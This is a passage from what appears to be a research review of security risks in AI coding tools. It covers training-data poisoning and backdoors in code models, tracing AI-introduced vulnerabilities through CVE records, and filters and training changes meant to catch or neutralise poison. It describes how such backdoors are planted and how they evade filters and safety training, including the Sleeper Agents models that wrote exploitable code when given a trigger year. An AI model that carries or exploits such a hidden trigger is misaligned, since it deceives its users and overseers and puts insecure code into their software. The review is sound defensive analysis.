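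Researchers also need to compare a poisoned model with a clean one to see the attacker's effect. They can train both versions of a small open-weight model, but they cannot retrain a commercial assistant's model from scratch, and the companies' fine-tuning services give them control over only the last stage of training. That is a good reason to study small models, but the largest that Hossen and colleagues poisoned had 34 billion parameters, and researchers can only guess how well results at that size apply to current commercial models.

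Products also add tools and permissions. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) surveys the security of vibe coding, which means building software by describing it to an AI tool, often without reading the result. It concludes that most defences and benchmarks still assume an assistant that only makes suggestions. With an agent, several familiar weaknesses can combine into one attack. For instance, it might install a fake package, run it and pass on a password it finds. A benchmark that tests one weakness at a time would miss this combination.

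### Do models copy the flaws they are shown?

Wu and colleagues showed insecure code to six models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. They mostly did not find that it made the models write more insecure code, although one would expect it to.

Wu and colleagues took 200 short functions with known vulnerabilities, covering 75 types of flaw, along with their repaired versions. They gave models either the vulnerable or the repaired version, with the same instructions. Showing the vulnerable version raised the rate of flaws by only 1.0% to 5.5%, depending on the model, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Asking the models to imitate the example exactly made little difference. The repaired functions did not make the answers safer either. Wu and colleagues conclude that these flaws come more from patterns the models learned in training than from the code they were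 shown.

The experiment could have missed a moderate effect, though. Wu and colleagues put the baseline rate of flaws at 45%. With 200 functions in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about ten percentage points either way.

The method of checking answers may also have hidden some of the effect. The team used a language-model prompt to look for vulnerabilities. If the checker judges a share $a$ of both flawed and sound programs correctly, and the true rates of flaws in the two groups are $q_1$ and $q_0$, then

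$$\text{measured difference} = (2a - 1)(q_1 - q_0)$$

In a separate experiment in the same review, the six models had F1 scores of only 0.61 to 0.66 at spotting vulnerable functions. If the checker here was right 65% of the time, a true difference of 15 points would have been measured as 4.5 points.

Sun and colleagues later found that agents did write much less secure code in insecure projects, as intuition would predict but contrary to the earlier experiment. Their models were newer, but the difference in task probably matters more, because an agent adding to a real project has good reason to follow that project's conventions, whereas the models in the earlier experiment were given one isolated function. A company that had read only the 2025 result might have used agents on an old, insecure codebase without much worry.

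### Results that arrive late

By the time Wu and colleagues' review appeared in December 2025, OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and Google had moved from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3. Studies of real projects also lag behind the models. *Between the Commits* (2026) describes a collection of 932,791 pull requests by coding agents in 116,211 repositories. The collection is one of the largest of its kind but ends on 1 August 2025, before recent improvements in the models. Another study of flaws in AI-written code relied mainly on data from the ChatGPT-3.5 period.

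The AI Accountability Lab's lists contain 15 entries for Anthropic models released since August 2025, or nearly one a month.

The percentage of insecure answers measured in a 2024 model is weak evidence about a 2026 model. But an experiment on how bad examples change a model may still be informative years later, if newer models learn in much the same way.

Vendors can also rewrite a product's hidden instructions in any update, so another team that repeats a test a month later and gets a different result may not be able to find out why. A downloaded open-weight model does not change, so others can repeat an experiment on it exactly. This is another reason so much of the research uses open-weight models rather than the ones most programmers use.

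### Tracing a vulnerability back to an AI tool

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* is an attempt to count vulnerabilities that AI tools have introduced into real software. It starts from public security notices, including entries in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the standard public list of known flaws. For each notice, it looks for the commit that fixed the problem. It then runs git blame, which shows the commit that last changed each line, to find the commit that introduced the faulty code.

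If that commit has an AI tool's signature, such as a co-author tag or a bot's email address, the tracker flags it. The Vibe Security Radar site lists 40 tools whose signatures it can recognise. Finally, a language model analyses the fix to identify the flaw and assess whether the flagged commit caused it.

The latest count, covering May 2025 to 24 March 2026, is 78 vulnerabilities, 43 of them critical or high in severity. An earlier total of 74 included about 18 from 2025 and 56 from the first three months of 2026, according to Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*.

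Hanqing Zhao, who founded the tracker, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* that the true number was probably five to ten times higher than the tracker's count, or roughly 400 to 700 cases in open-source software. The tracker misses cases because Copilot's inline suggestions leave no trace in a commit, and some programmers delete the tags that other tools add. Zhao's example was OpenClaw, an open-source project with more than 300 security notices. Its developers rely heavily on AI but had removed most of the traces, so the team could confirm only about 20 cases.

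Zhao's range is an informal estimate from projects like that one, and it seems to correct only for missing signatures. The tracker had also scanned 46,831 notices and found a fix for just 24% of them. If AI tools caused flaws at the same rate in the other 76%, the total would be about four times higher again. (That is a big assumption, since many notices without a public fix probably concern commercial software whose code nobody outside can read.)

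A fair comparison of the security of AI-written and human-written code would need code of the same age and kind. The 78 cases are only 0.7% of the roughly 11,200 notices with a fix, while Zhao says that Claude Code alone made over 4% of public GitHub commits in February 2026. These figures could suggest the opposite conclusion, that AI-written code is remarkably safe, but many of the flaws that people report this year are in code written long before these tools existed, and flaws in new code take time to come to light.

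Some of the 78 could also be wrong. A signature is evidence that an agent took part in a commit, but it doesn't show that the agent wrote the faulty lines. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), a study of AI tools' part in repairing vulnerabilities, treats its matches only as candidates, because anyone can write anything in a commit's author information and a tool's name may also be a person's. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) adds that programmers often mix AI-written code with their own. In one example, GitHub Copilot introduced a command injection risk (a way for an attacker to run commands) into the project hysteria2, and a later commit made with Copilot's help removed it.

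Flaws caused by missing code are especially hard to trace, and models often leave out code such as login checks. A repair that only adds the missing check changes no existing line for git blame to follow, so tracing the flaw means guessing from nearby lines.

The tracker's results also cannot be used to rank the tools. Claude Code appears most often, but it always signs its commits and many people use it. Zhao's team plans to recognise AI-written code by its style instead, which would cover unsigned commits but add a new source of error, since models learned their style from human programmers.

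Researchers can avoid the tracing problem by starting with software they already believe an AI tool built. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) collected such applications and used several AI agents to audit their code for vulnerabilities. Finding out how many of the flaws in such an audit are due to AI requires the same audit of similar applications that people wrote themselves, because many of those would have flaws too.

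### More reported flaws, but not necessarily more flaws

The total number of recorded vulnerabilities does not show how AI coding assistants affect security either. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 were added to the public record in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI, which people now use to find flaws.

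If software contains $N$ undiscovered flaws and people find and report a share $d$ of them in a year, the number of reports is

$$R = N \times d$$

Doubling $d$ doubles the number of reports even if nobody has introduced new flaws. There is good evidence that $d$ has risen. The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs* describes a chart by the research group Epoch AI in which 21 organisations reported about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record. The climb began in April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) mentions other causes, including organisations clearing backlogs and people examining open-source projects that nobody had looked at closely before.

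$N$ may have risen too, since there is more software and assistants do write flaws, but the total does not show by how much. Better searching would also raise Georgia Tech's count, even if assistants introduced no new flaws.

### A vulnerability list built for software versions

A CVE entry identifies which versions of a product have a particular flaw, so that users can install a fixed version. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm its confidentiality, integrity or availability. Each entry must name at least one affected product. The organisation with the closest connection to the product, often its supplier, gets the first chance to assign an entry. For a model, that would often be the developer.

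The rules do not exclude models, since nobody may grant or refuse an entry solely because the technology is or isn't AI. Assigners may, but don't have to, treat a product as having a vulnerability if someone has modified it to make it malicious, for example by adding a backdoor. A model file with a planted backdoor could therefore get an entry, although it is less clear whether poisoning a model before its first release counts as modifying it.

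A change in how often a model writes insecure code fits much less well. CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 gave insecure answers more often when prompts contained certain words. No single answer is the flaw, because the model might have given it without those words. Developers would also have to retrain the model rather than correct a line of code.

An insecure program that the model wrote can get a CVE entry once somebody publishes it and somebody else finds the problem. But the entry identifies the program, not the model, so unless someone records which model wrote the code, a hundred such entries would look unrelated.

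NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that CVE entries should almost never be about a model. NVIDIA reasons that most attacks on models exploit either normal behaviour that all models share or a weakness in the surrounding application, so an entry for one model would not help anyone fix anything. NVIDIA has an interest in this conclusion because it releases models itself. The position is still reasonable for prompt injection, which affects nearly every model and which an application can help contain.

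The argument is weaker for a model that writes insecure code, because the surrounding application may be working as intended. NVIDIA accepts one possible exception, a model that someone has deliberately backdoored through its training data. A public entry would be useful in that case because users can identify and replace the specific model file. Even then, NVIDIA would often prefer to rely on checks of where the data and the model came from.

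The CVE rules require a single identifier when several products are vulnerable because they share the same code. If assigners applied this rule to model parameters, one entry could warn the users of every product that runs the same vulnerable model, provided the vendors knew and disclosed which model they used.

Researchers are still studying how well the CVE list has handled AI so far. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, sorted entries from 2021 to 2025 into those unrelated to AI, those about the AI supply chain and those about attacks on AI systems. Meanwhile, the people who assign entries have less time for hard cases. Participants at a CVE Program (2026) forum in July said AI-assisted reports were increasing the workload at every stage, from checking a report to assigning it a number.

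### What outsiders could find out without the developers

Much of the missing evidence could be gathered with enough money and time. Independent researchers could test current products every month, recording the exact version and running enough tasks to detect modest changes. They could repeat the flaw-copying experiment with more functions and check the answers with working exploits. They could also audit AI-built applications alongside human-written ones of the same age. Open-source projects could ask contributors to keep AI tools' signatures in their commits, which would make AI-generated code much easier to trace.

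Poisoning experiments on larger models are also possible if someone pays for the computing. Researchers would learn most from models whose full training set is public, because they could then add a few hundred poisoned examples to realistic data and change nothing else.

Other questions depend on records that only the companies have. An outsider cannot find out who supplied the instruction pairs for a commercial model, what the developer removed from them, or whether anyone has found a deliberate attempt at poisoning. Only a vendor's logs would show how often users accept an insecure suggestion, or which lines in a project came from an inline completion that left no signature. The companies could let an outside examiner search the training data and logs under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the findings.

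## Can poisoned examples be found before training?

A developer who has the training data can try to remove poisoned examples before training. Researchers have proposed filters that look for answers that don't fit their instructions, examples that a model processes in an unusual way, text that seems out of place, and known security flaws. Some of these filters work very well against attacks that leave the sign they look for, but they do much worse when a poisoned answer does exactly what the instruction asked but is insecure.

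### Checking answers against instructions

Hossen and colleagues used the simplest filter. They gave GPT-3.5 each instruction with its answer, asked whether the two matched, and discarded the pairs that didn't. The method relies on harmful code being unrelated to the request. This was true of their own attacks, since code that lets an outsider into the computer has nothing to do with a request for a factorial function.

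The test of the filter used more poison than the main experiments. Poisoned examples made up 10% of the data for the conspicuous version of each attack and 5% for the less conspicuous versions. After filtering, the triggerless attacks succeeded between 2.4% and 4.6% of the time and the backdoor attacks between 0.5% and 1.6%.

The team reports these success rates but not the share of poisoned examples that the filter caught, which can be roughly estimated. A poisoning rate of 10% is about 1,640 examples. In the main experiments, about 82 poisoned examples were enough for the triggerless attack to work at least 60% of the time on every model. Far fewer than 60% of attacks worked after filtering, so it is likely that fewer than 82 examples got through and the filter caught at least 95%. The success rates don't measure how many good examples GPT-3.5 threw away.

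Hossen and colleagues warn that an attacker could write poisoned answers that do fit their instructions. Insecure code often fits the instruction it answers. For example, code that generates a 1,024-bit RSA key matches a request for an RSA key, so the judge would also have to notice that the key is too short. Tests by Wu and colleagues showed that language models are not very good at this.

A more detailed list of questions may not be enough either. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a judge that also considered safety and privacy, and three programs that look for unusual text. The poisoned examples were meant to make a model reveal proprietary data, and most configurations of the four filters found none of them.

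### Looking for a separate group inside the model

Two older methods look at how a model processes an example rather than at the example's content. Both require the developer to train a model on the suspect data, remove the suspicious examples, and train again.

The spectral signatures method comes from research on images by Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, called a representation. Let $R_i$ be the representation of example $i$ in a chosen layer, and let $\bar R$ be the average over all examples with the same label. The method subtracts $\bar R$ from every $R_i$ and finds the direction $v$ in which the results vary most (the top singular vector of the matrix that contains them). Each example then gets a score:

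$$\tau_i = \bigl((R_i - \bar R)\cdot v\bigr)^2$$

If the clean examples are scattered around one centre and the poisoned ones around another, the direction of greatest variation should run roughly from one centre to the other. Because there are fewer poisoned examples, they lie further from the overall average and get higher scores. The developer guesses the largest number of examples that could be poisoned, removes one and a half times that many of the highest-scoring examples, and retrains the model.

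Tran and his co-authors prove that this works if the two centres are far enough apart. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share, let $\mu_C$ and $\mu_P$ be the centres of the clean and poisoned groups, and let $\sigma^2$ be an upper limit on the variance of each group in any direction. The condition is

$$\lVert \mu_C - \mu_P \rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

The centres must be about $11\sigma$ apart when 5% of the data is poisoned, about $24\sigma$ at 1%, and about $77\sigma$ at 0.1%. The method can still work at shorter distances, and the formula's constant of 6 is somewhat arbitrary, but the formula shows why rare poison is harder to find. On a standard set of small images, adding 250 poisoned pictures to the 5,000 for one label made a network misclassify more than 90% of the pictures that contained the trigger. After filtering and retraining, the error rate on such pictures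 was within 1% of a clean network's.

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi adapted the method to source code in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (2020). Code varies in more ways than small images do, so they scored examples along ten directions instead of one, and later researchers mostly used the same number.

The usual setting for spectral signature detection is often a poor choice. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) tried 28 settings against nine backdoor attacks on two small models that write short descriptions of code. Another setting beat the usual one in six of the nine cases. In one of those six, with 5% of the data poisoned, the attack still succeeded every time after filtering with the usual setting, but only 4.3% of the time with the best one.

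Le and colleagues picked each best setting after seeing the results, which a developer with a suspect dataset cannot do. No setting was best in every case, and a developer who doesn't know how much of the data is poisoned cannot know which to choose. When 1% of the data was poisoned, attacks succeeded 11% of the time on average if the filter used ten or more directions and 98% of the time if it used fewer. At 5%, using fewer directions was slightly better.

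The team also tried a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, at a poisoning rate of 1%. Changing the setting halved the success rates of two attacks, from 25% to 12.5% and from 100% to 50%, but the third attack still worked every time. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) likewise reports that spectral signatures were ineffective on code models when the poisoning rate was extremely low.

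Le and colleagues also found that a filter's recall, the share of poisoned examples it catches, was a weak guide to whether it stopped the attack. Across all their tests the correlation was only 0.31, compared with 0.76 for the share of the remaining data that was clean. A filter can remove most of the poisoned examples and still leave enough for the backdoor to work.

Activation clustering is a similar idea from the same year. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) observe in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* that a poisoned network can give two inputs the same label for different reasons. It might label one picture "speed limit" because it shows a speed limit sign, and another because it shows a stop sign with the attacker's sticker on it. Their method records the output of the network's last hidden layer for each example, groups the examples by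 label, and compresses each record to a few numbers. It then splits each label's examples in two using k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a fixed number of groups by distance.

K-means always returns two groups, even if nothing is poisoned, so the developer needs a rule for deciding whether one of them is poisoned. One rule is to suspect a group that is much smaller than the other, because clean data tended to split about evenly. Another is to train a new model without the suspect group and see whether it gives those examples a different label. In the original tests, on images and film reviews, k-means usually put more than 99% of the poisoned examples in a separate group from the clean ones.

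Instruction data has no short list of labels, because every answer is a different program. Clustering therefore has to separate the poisoned examples from all the ordinary code at once, but such a varied collection can be split in two in many other ways.

### Looking for tokens that do not belong

A trigger that an attacker has inserted into ordinary text often reads oddly. ONION, a defence that Fanchao Qi and others published in 2021, uses a language model to find such words. It computes the perplexity of the whole text, $p_0$, and then the perplexity with the $i$-th word deleted, $p_i$. The word's suspicion score is

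$$\delta_i = p_0 - p_i$$

A high score means the text became much more predictable without the word. According to *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022), the standard version of ONION uses GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, so it needs little compute by current standards. ONION assumes the trigger is out of place. *RAP* (2021) reports that ONION worked well against rare-word triggers but not against triggers that are whole natural sentences, which hardly change the perplexity.

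ONION also works badly on code, where many legitimate tokens are hard to predict. In *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a version using CodeLlama flagged 63% to 80% of clean examples, depending on the task, but only 25% to 43% of poisoned ones.

The same paper introduces KillBadCode, which adds up the evidence over the whole dataset. An unusual variable name may look suspicious in one program, but it probably won't appear in hundreds of others, whereas a trigger has to recur for the model to learn it. KillBadCode first trains a very simple language model, which predicts each token from the three before it, on about 2,000 pieces of code that the developer trusts. Let $e(s)$ be that model's average loss per token on a program $s$, and let $s_{-i}$ be the program without its $i$-th token. The total score of a token $t$ is

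$$S(t) = \sum_{s}\ \sum_{i:\,s_i = t} \max\bigl(0,\ e(s) - e(s_{-i})\bigr)$$

The program takes the ten tokens with the highest totals and deletes every example that contains any of them.

The simple model works better here. When the team used CodeLlama instead, the share of clean examples flagged in one test rose from 3.8% to 92.9%. The team attributes this to large models using the rest of the program to interpret an odd token, which makes the token stand out less.

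KillBadCode was tested in 20 scenarios, combining five kinds of backdoor with four tasks: finding defects, finding duplicate code, searching for code and repairing it. In each, 1% of the training examples were poisoned. KillBadCode reportedly caught all of them and wrongly flagged 8.30% of clean examples on average, although the individual results in the paper average about 6.8%. Spectral signatures caught between 1% and 26% of the poisoned examples on average, depending on the task. KillBadCode still caught about 95% of the poisoned examples from two attacks designed with knowledge of it.

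Because poisoned examples are rare, a filter with a false positive rate of 8.30% would discard far more clean examples than poisoned ones. In a set of 10,000 examples with 100 poisoned ones, it would discard all 100 along with about 820 clean ones, for a precision of 11%. The paper gives average precisions of about 90% or more for each task. Those figures are impossible at a poisoning rate of 1% if the false positive rate has its usual meaning, so the team must have calculated either the precision or the false positive rate differently. Losing 8% of the clean data seems to do little harm, since models trained on the filtered data scored about as well on their ordinary tasks as models trained on clean data.

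Another result is hard to reconcile with perfect recall. In one code-repair test, the model trained on filtered data still wrote the attacker's program for 15% of the inputs containing the trigger. A clean model never did, so a model trained on data with all the poison removed should not either.

The method is also sensitive to its settings. When the team used a different tokenizer, average recall on the defect task fell from 100% to 8%. The method examines only code, so a developer with instruction data would need another way to check the instructions. And it relies on finding a recurring trigger, which triggerless poisoning doesn't have.

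### When there is no trigger

*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested whether spectral signatures, activation clustering and Semgrep, a static analysis tool, could detect triggerless poisoning. The training set held 1,200 pairs of a plain-language description and a piece of Python code. For each poisoned pair, Improta kept the description and replaced the secure code with a vulnerable version that did the same job. The poisoned share rose from 0% to 20% in steps of 60 examples. Improta trained three models on each version of the data and then applied the filters. Semgrep needs no trained model, so it gives one result for each dataset.

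| Poisoned share | Spectral signatures, F1 with the best model | Semgrep, precision | Semgrep, recall | Semgrep, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| 15% | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| 20% | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

The best F1 score for spectral signatures was 0.34, with the CodeT5+ model and 20% of the data poisoned. Flagging every example would score about the same, 0.33, because precision would be 0.20 and recall 1. With the weakest model, CodeBERT, the method was no better than chance. At a poisoning rate of 5%, it flagged about 10% of the data and found 10% of the poisoned examples.

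Activation clustering did slightly better, with a best F1 score of 0.40, again at 20%. Improta tried four versions, and none was consistently good. They were also unreliable on a clean dataset, where one version flagged 61% of the data and another flagged 1%.

This is to be expected, given the assumptions behind the two methods. Poisoned examples with a trigger share a feature that the model can learn. In Improta's data, the poisoned examples covered several kinds of flaw and looked much like the secure code they replaced, so there was no reason to expect them to form a separate group.

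Semgrep was the best of the three. At a poisoning rate of 5%, 60 of the 1,200 examples were poisoned. Semgrep flagged 35 of them, along with 80 clean examples, so its precision was 0.30 (35/115) and its recall was 0.58 (35/60).

The scores in the table improve as the poisoning rate rises, but Semgrep was hardly any better at recognising a poisoned example, since its recall stayed near 0.6. Precision rose mostly because there was more poison to find. If a filter catches a share $r$ of the poisoned examples and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the clean ones, its precision at a poisoning rate of $\pi$ is

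$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

When 5% of the data was poisoned, Semgrep flagged 58% of the poisoned examples ($r = 0.58$) and 7% of the clean ones ($f = 80/1{,}140$). If these rates held with 1% of the data poisoned, precision would fall to about 8%. In a set of 100,000 examples with 250 poisoned ones, Semgrep would flag about 7,000 clean examples and miss roughly 100 poisoned ones. Hossen and colleagues needed 81 poisoned examples for a working backdoor, although they planted a different kind of code.

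A developer might still run such a tool because it is fast, doesn't require training a model first, and removes vulnerable code, which is worth doing even if nobody planted it. But it finds only the flaws its rules describe, and Yan, Wang and colleagues had already shown with CodeBreaker that an attack could evade static analysis.

Improta's models were small and old. CodeT5+ and the third model, AST-T5, had about 220 million parameters each, and CodeBERT produced such poor code that its internal representations may have been of little use. Improta chose these models, arguing that the two representation methods only apply to networks with a separate encoder and decoder, which current code models do not have. This restriction seems too strict, because Le and colleagues ran spectral signatures on Qwen2.5-Coder, which has no separate encoder. A larger model might represent secure and insecure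 code more distinctly, which would help these filters, but Improta's study did not test this.

### Filters for larger models

One of the better results on a larger model comes from Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, who tested their filter mainly on Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023. For each example, the filter computes the gradient for the model's output layer. The gradient is a matrix, and its singular values $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_k$ measure how strongly it acts in different directions. GradSentry takes the 16 largest, divides each by their sum to get $p_1, \dots, p_{16}$, and calculates

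$$\bar H = -\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j \log p_j$$

The score is near 0 if the gradient acts mostly in one direction and near 1 if it is spread evenly. Zhao and colleagues expect poisoned examples to score higher, because each one has to teach the model both the normal task and the link between trigger and bad output. The program plots all the scores and puts the cut-off in the valley between the low and high groups. It takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, so 100,000 examples would take about an hour.

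GradSentry caught every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of four question-answering datasets and four backdoor attacks, with 10% of the data poisoned. Filtering cut the attacks' success rate from between 50% and 99.5% to zero. F1 scores ranged from 0.70 to above 0.99. With perfect recall, an F1 score of 0.70 means a precision of 0.54, so nearly half of the examples flagged on the hardest dataset were clean. Recall was still 100% with 1% of the data poisoned.

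It is hard to say whether this would work for code. The answers in question-answering datasets are usually a few words long, and all four attacks added the same sentence with a link to them. For the output layer, the gradient is a sum with one term for each token of the answer:

$$G = \sum_{t} (q_t - y_t)\, h_t^{\top}$$

Here $q_t$ is the model's list of probabilities for the $t$-th token, $y_t$ is the corresponding list with a 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others, and $h_t$ is the model's last internal representation before that token. A sum of three such terms can have at most three nonzero singular values, while a sum of fifteen can have fifteen. GradSentry may therefore be partly detecting that the poisoned answers were longer. Programs are long whether or not they are poisoned, and changing 2,048 to 1,024 doesn't lengthen them. Zhao and colleagues did not test triggerless poisoning.

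Filters did worse in other recent studies. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) studied poison hidden in training data advertised as raising a model's benchmark scores. A filter that looked for high perplexity, set to flag 5% of clean examples, caught 2.8% of the poisoned ones in one test and none of those with a meaning-based trigger. Flagging examples at random would have caught about 5%. The poisoned examples were more predictable than the clean ones, the opposite of what ONION assumes. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a poisoning attack that survived 11 defences applied to the data, including paraphrasing every example with another model, and recommends also inspecting the trained model.

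None of these newer studies repeats Improta's test on a large, current code model, so it is still unclear how well a filter would find insecure but working answers in such a model's instruction data.

### Records of where the data came from

Developers can also try to control who can alter the data. Improta notes that they often collect training data automatically from sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, and rarely check its security systematically. A cryptographic signature at least protects such a dataset after it is published. The publisher runs the file through a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character, and signs the fingerprint with a secret key. Anyone who downloads the file can recompute the fingerprint and check the signature with the publisher's public key.

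Signing a dataset release stops an attacker who breaks into the download server, or takes over the publisher's account without getting the key. It doesn't protect against poison that was already in the file when the publisher signed it. If a maintainer accepted 200 poisoned examples from a contributor last month, the signature on this month's release will still be valid.

Records for individual examples are more useful against such a contributor. A record might give the account that submitted the example, the date, the commit or web page it came from, and the model that wrote it, if any. A developer could then accept data only from sources with a known history, or keep a small trusted set of the kind KillBadCode needs. But the records depend on people filling them in accurately, and a trusted contributor may have copied an answer from elsewhere or generated it with a poisoned model.

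Records of where each training example came from are most useful once somebody has found a poisoned example. The developer can use them to remove everything from the same account or web page at once, and to work out which earlier models trained on it. Otherwise, the developer has to find each of the other poisoned examples separately, with filters that may miss many.

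## Can training resist poison, or a poisoned model be repaired?

Filters miss some poisoned examples, and a company that downloads a finished model has no training data to filter. Researchers have therefore also tried changing the training so that poison has less effect, and repairing models after training.

More training on clean examples is a reasonable way to repair a model after triggerless poisoning. A backdoor is harder to remove this way because clean text almost never contains the trigger. A backdoored model also already answers clean requests well, so its loss on them is low and further training is likely to change it little.

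### Backdoors that survived safety training

The best-known evidence comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave one year and exploitable code when it gave the next. They then applied the standard safety training of the time, including fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which researchers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. The backdoors could survive all of this training, and were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the bad behaviour without removing it.

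Hubinger and colleagues built these backdoors on purpose and controlled the whole training process. Their result shows that a backdoor can survive safety training, not that every backdoor will.

Later results are mixed. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted eight backdoors in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, then trained it on about 84 million tokens of ordinary web text. The backdoors worked as well as before. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, fine-tuned backdoored versions of Llama 2 7B on 128 clean examples. Attack success fell from 83.5% to 1.8% when the trigger was a style of writing, but only to 80.3% when it was a rare token. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which case applies.

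### A loss function that discounts surprising answers

A developer who controls the training can instead change the loss function. *Defending Code Language Models against Backdoor Attacks with Deceptive Cross-Entropy Loss* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proposes such a change, called DeCE, for code models.

DeCE relies on a pattern called early learning. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, code models trained on poisoned data learned the main task first and the backdoor later. In one test, attack success stayed low before jumping to nearly 90% by the third epoch (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The researchers blame the ordinary loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the next token of the training answer. The slope of this loss is $-1/p$, so it gets steeper without limit as $p$ approaches zero. A poisoned token to which the model gives almost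 no probability therefore has a large effect on training.

DeCE mixes some of the correct answer into the model's prediction before calculating the loss. Let $y$ be the list with a 1 for the training answer's token and 0 for every other token, $V$ the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and $e$ the epoch. Then

$$y' = (1-\epsilon)\,y + \frac{\epsilon}{V}, \qquad p' = \alpha^{e} p + (1-\alpha^{e})\,y'$$

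and the loss for a single token is

$$\ell_{\text{DeCE}} = -\sum_{i} y'_i \log p'_i$$

where $i$ runs over the vocabulary. Training uses the average of this loss over all the tokens of the answer. The usual settings are $\alpha = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$. The factor $\alpha^e$ shrinks with each epoch, so the loss uses less of the model's real prediction and more of the answer key as training goes on. The $\epsilon$ part, called label smoothing, keeps the training signal from dying out. When the team set it to zero, the models' scores on the ordinary task fell to zero too.

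Without the smoothing, the loss on a token is $-\log(ap + 1 - a)$, where $a = \alpha^e$. Its slope is never steeper than $a/(1-a)$, which is 99 in epoch 1 and about 4.5 in epoch 20.

This doesn't fully explain the effect, because a model doesn't set $p$ directly. It computes a score for each token and converts the scores to probabilities. The ordinary loss pushes the correct token's score up with a strength of $1-p$, which never exceeds 1. With DeCE the strength is

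$$\frac{a\,p\,(1-p)}{a\,p + 1 - a}$$

which gives these values:

| Probability of the training answer's token | Ordinary loss | DeCE, epoch 1 | DeCE, epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

Under DeCE, the model learns almost nothing from a token to which it assigns a near-zero probability. DeCE should therefore work well against strange code inserted into a normal answer, but less well against an insecure option that the model already generates some of the time, such as a key length with a 10% probability. DeCE may also slow the learning of unusual but legitimate code, such as a company's own function names.

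DeCE's results against inserted code are strong. Yang and colleagues tested it on five models with 125 to 350 million parameters. In two tasks, the models wrote Python or Java containing database queries, and the poisoned answers had an SQL injection flaw. In the third, the models repaired Java code, and the poisoned repairs contained an infinite loop. The researchers poisoned 5% of the data for the writing tasks and 1% for the repair task. With the ordinary loss, attacks on one of the models, CodeT5, succeeded 93% to 99% of the time. With DeCE, no attack on any of the five models succeeded more than 0.05% of the time. The quality of ordinary output usually changed little, but in one test the similarity of CodeT5's answers to the reference answers fell from 74.7 to 71.7 on a 100-point scale.

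Other defences were less reliable. An older loss function for mislabelled data often did about as well, but left attack success above 90% in two of the repair tests. ONION, used here to remove odd words from requests, left attack success between 55% and 98% when the trigger appeared several times.

DeCE also worked on models closer to the ones people use. On CodeLlama 7B, it cut the success of three SQL injection attacks from at least 90% to zero. In a separate test the team trained the same model for two epochs on a public set of 15,800 coding examples, some of which taught it to add useless code. Attack success on HumanEval fell from 63.4% to 1.2%. The model solved 31.7% of the ordinary problems, compared with 26.8% after poisoning without DeCE and 32.9% with clean data. (The paper gives the poisoning rate for this test as 1%, 5% and 10% in different places.)

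Yang and colleagues did not test DeCE against an attacker who knows about it. They suggest that such an attacker could add enough poison for the model to learn the backdoor early, at a greater risk of discovery. An experiment by Schreiber and Goldstein gives this some support. When every training answer was insecure, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked up most of its skill at writing insecure code in the first fifth of training.

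### Planting harmless cues and then removing them

Kim and Lee's method, MB-Defense, deliberately adds more backdoors. It has two stages and requires developers to do the instruction tuning themselves.

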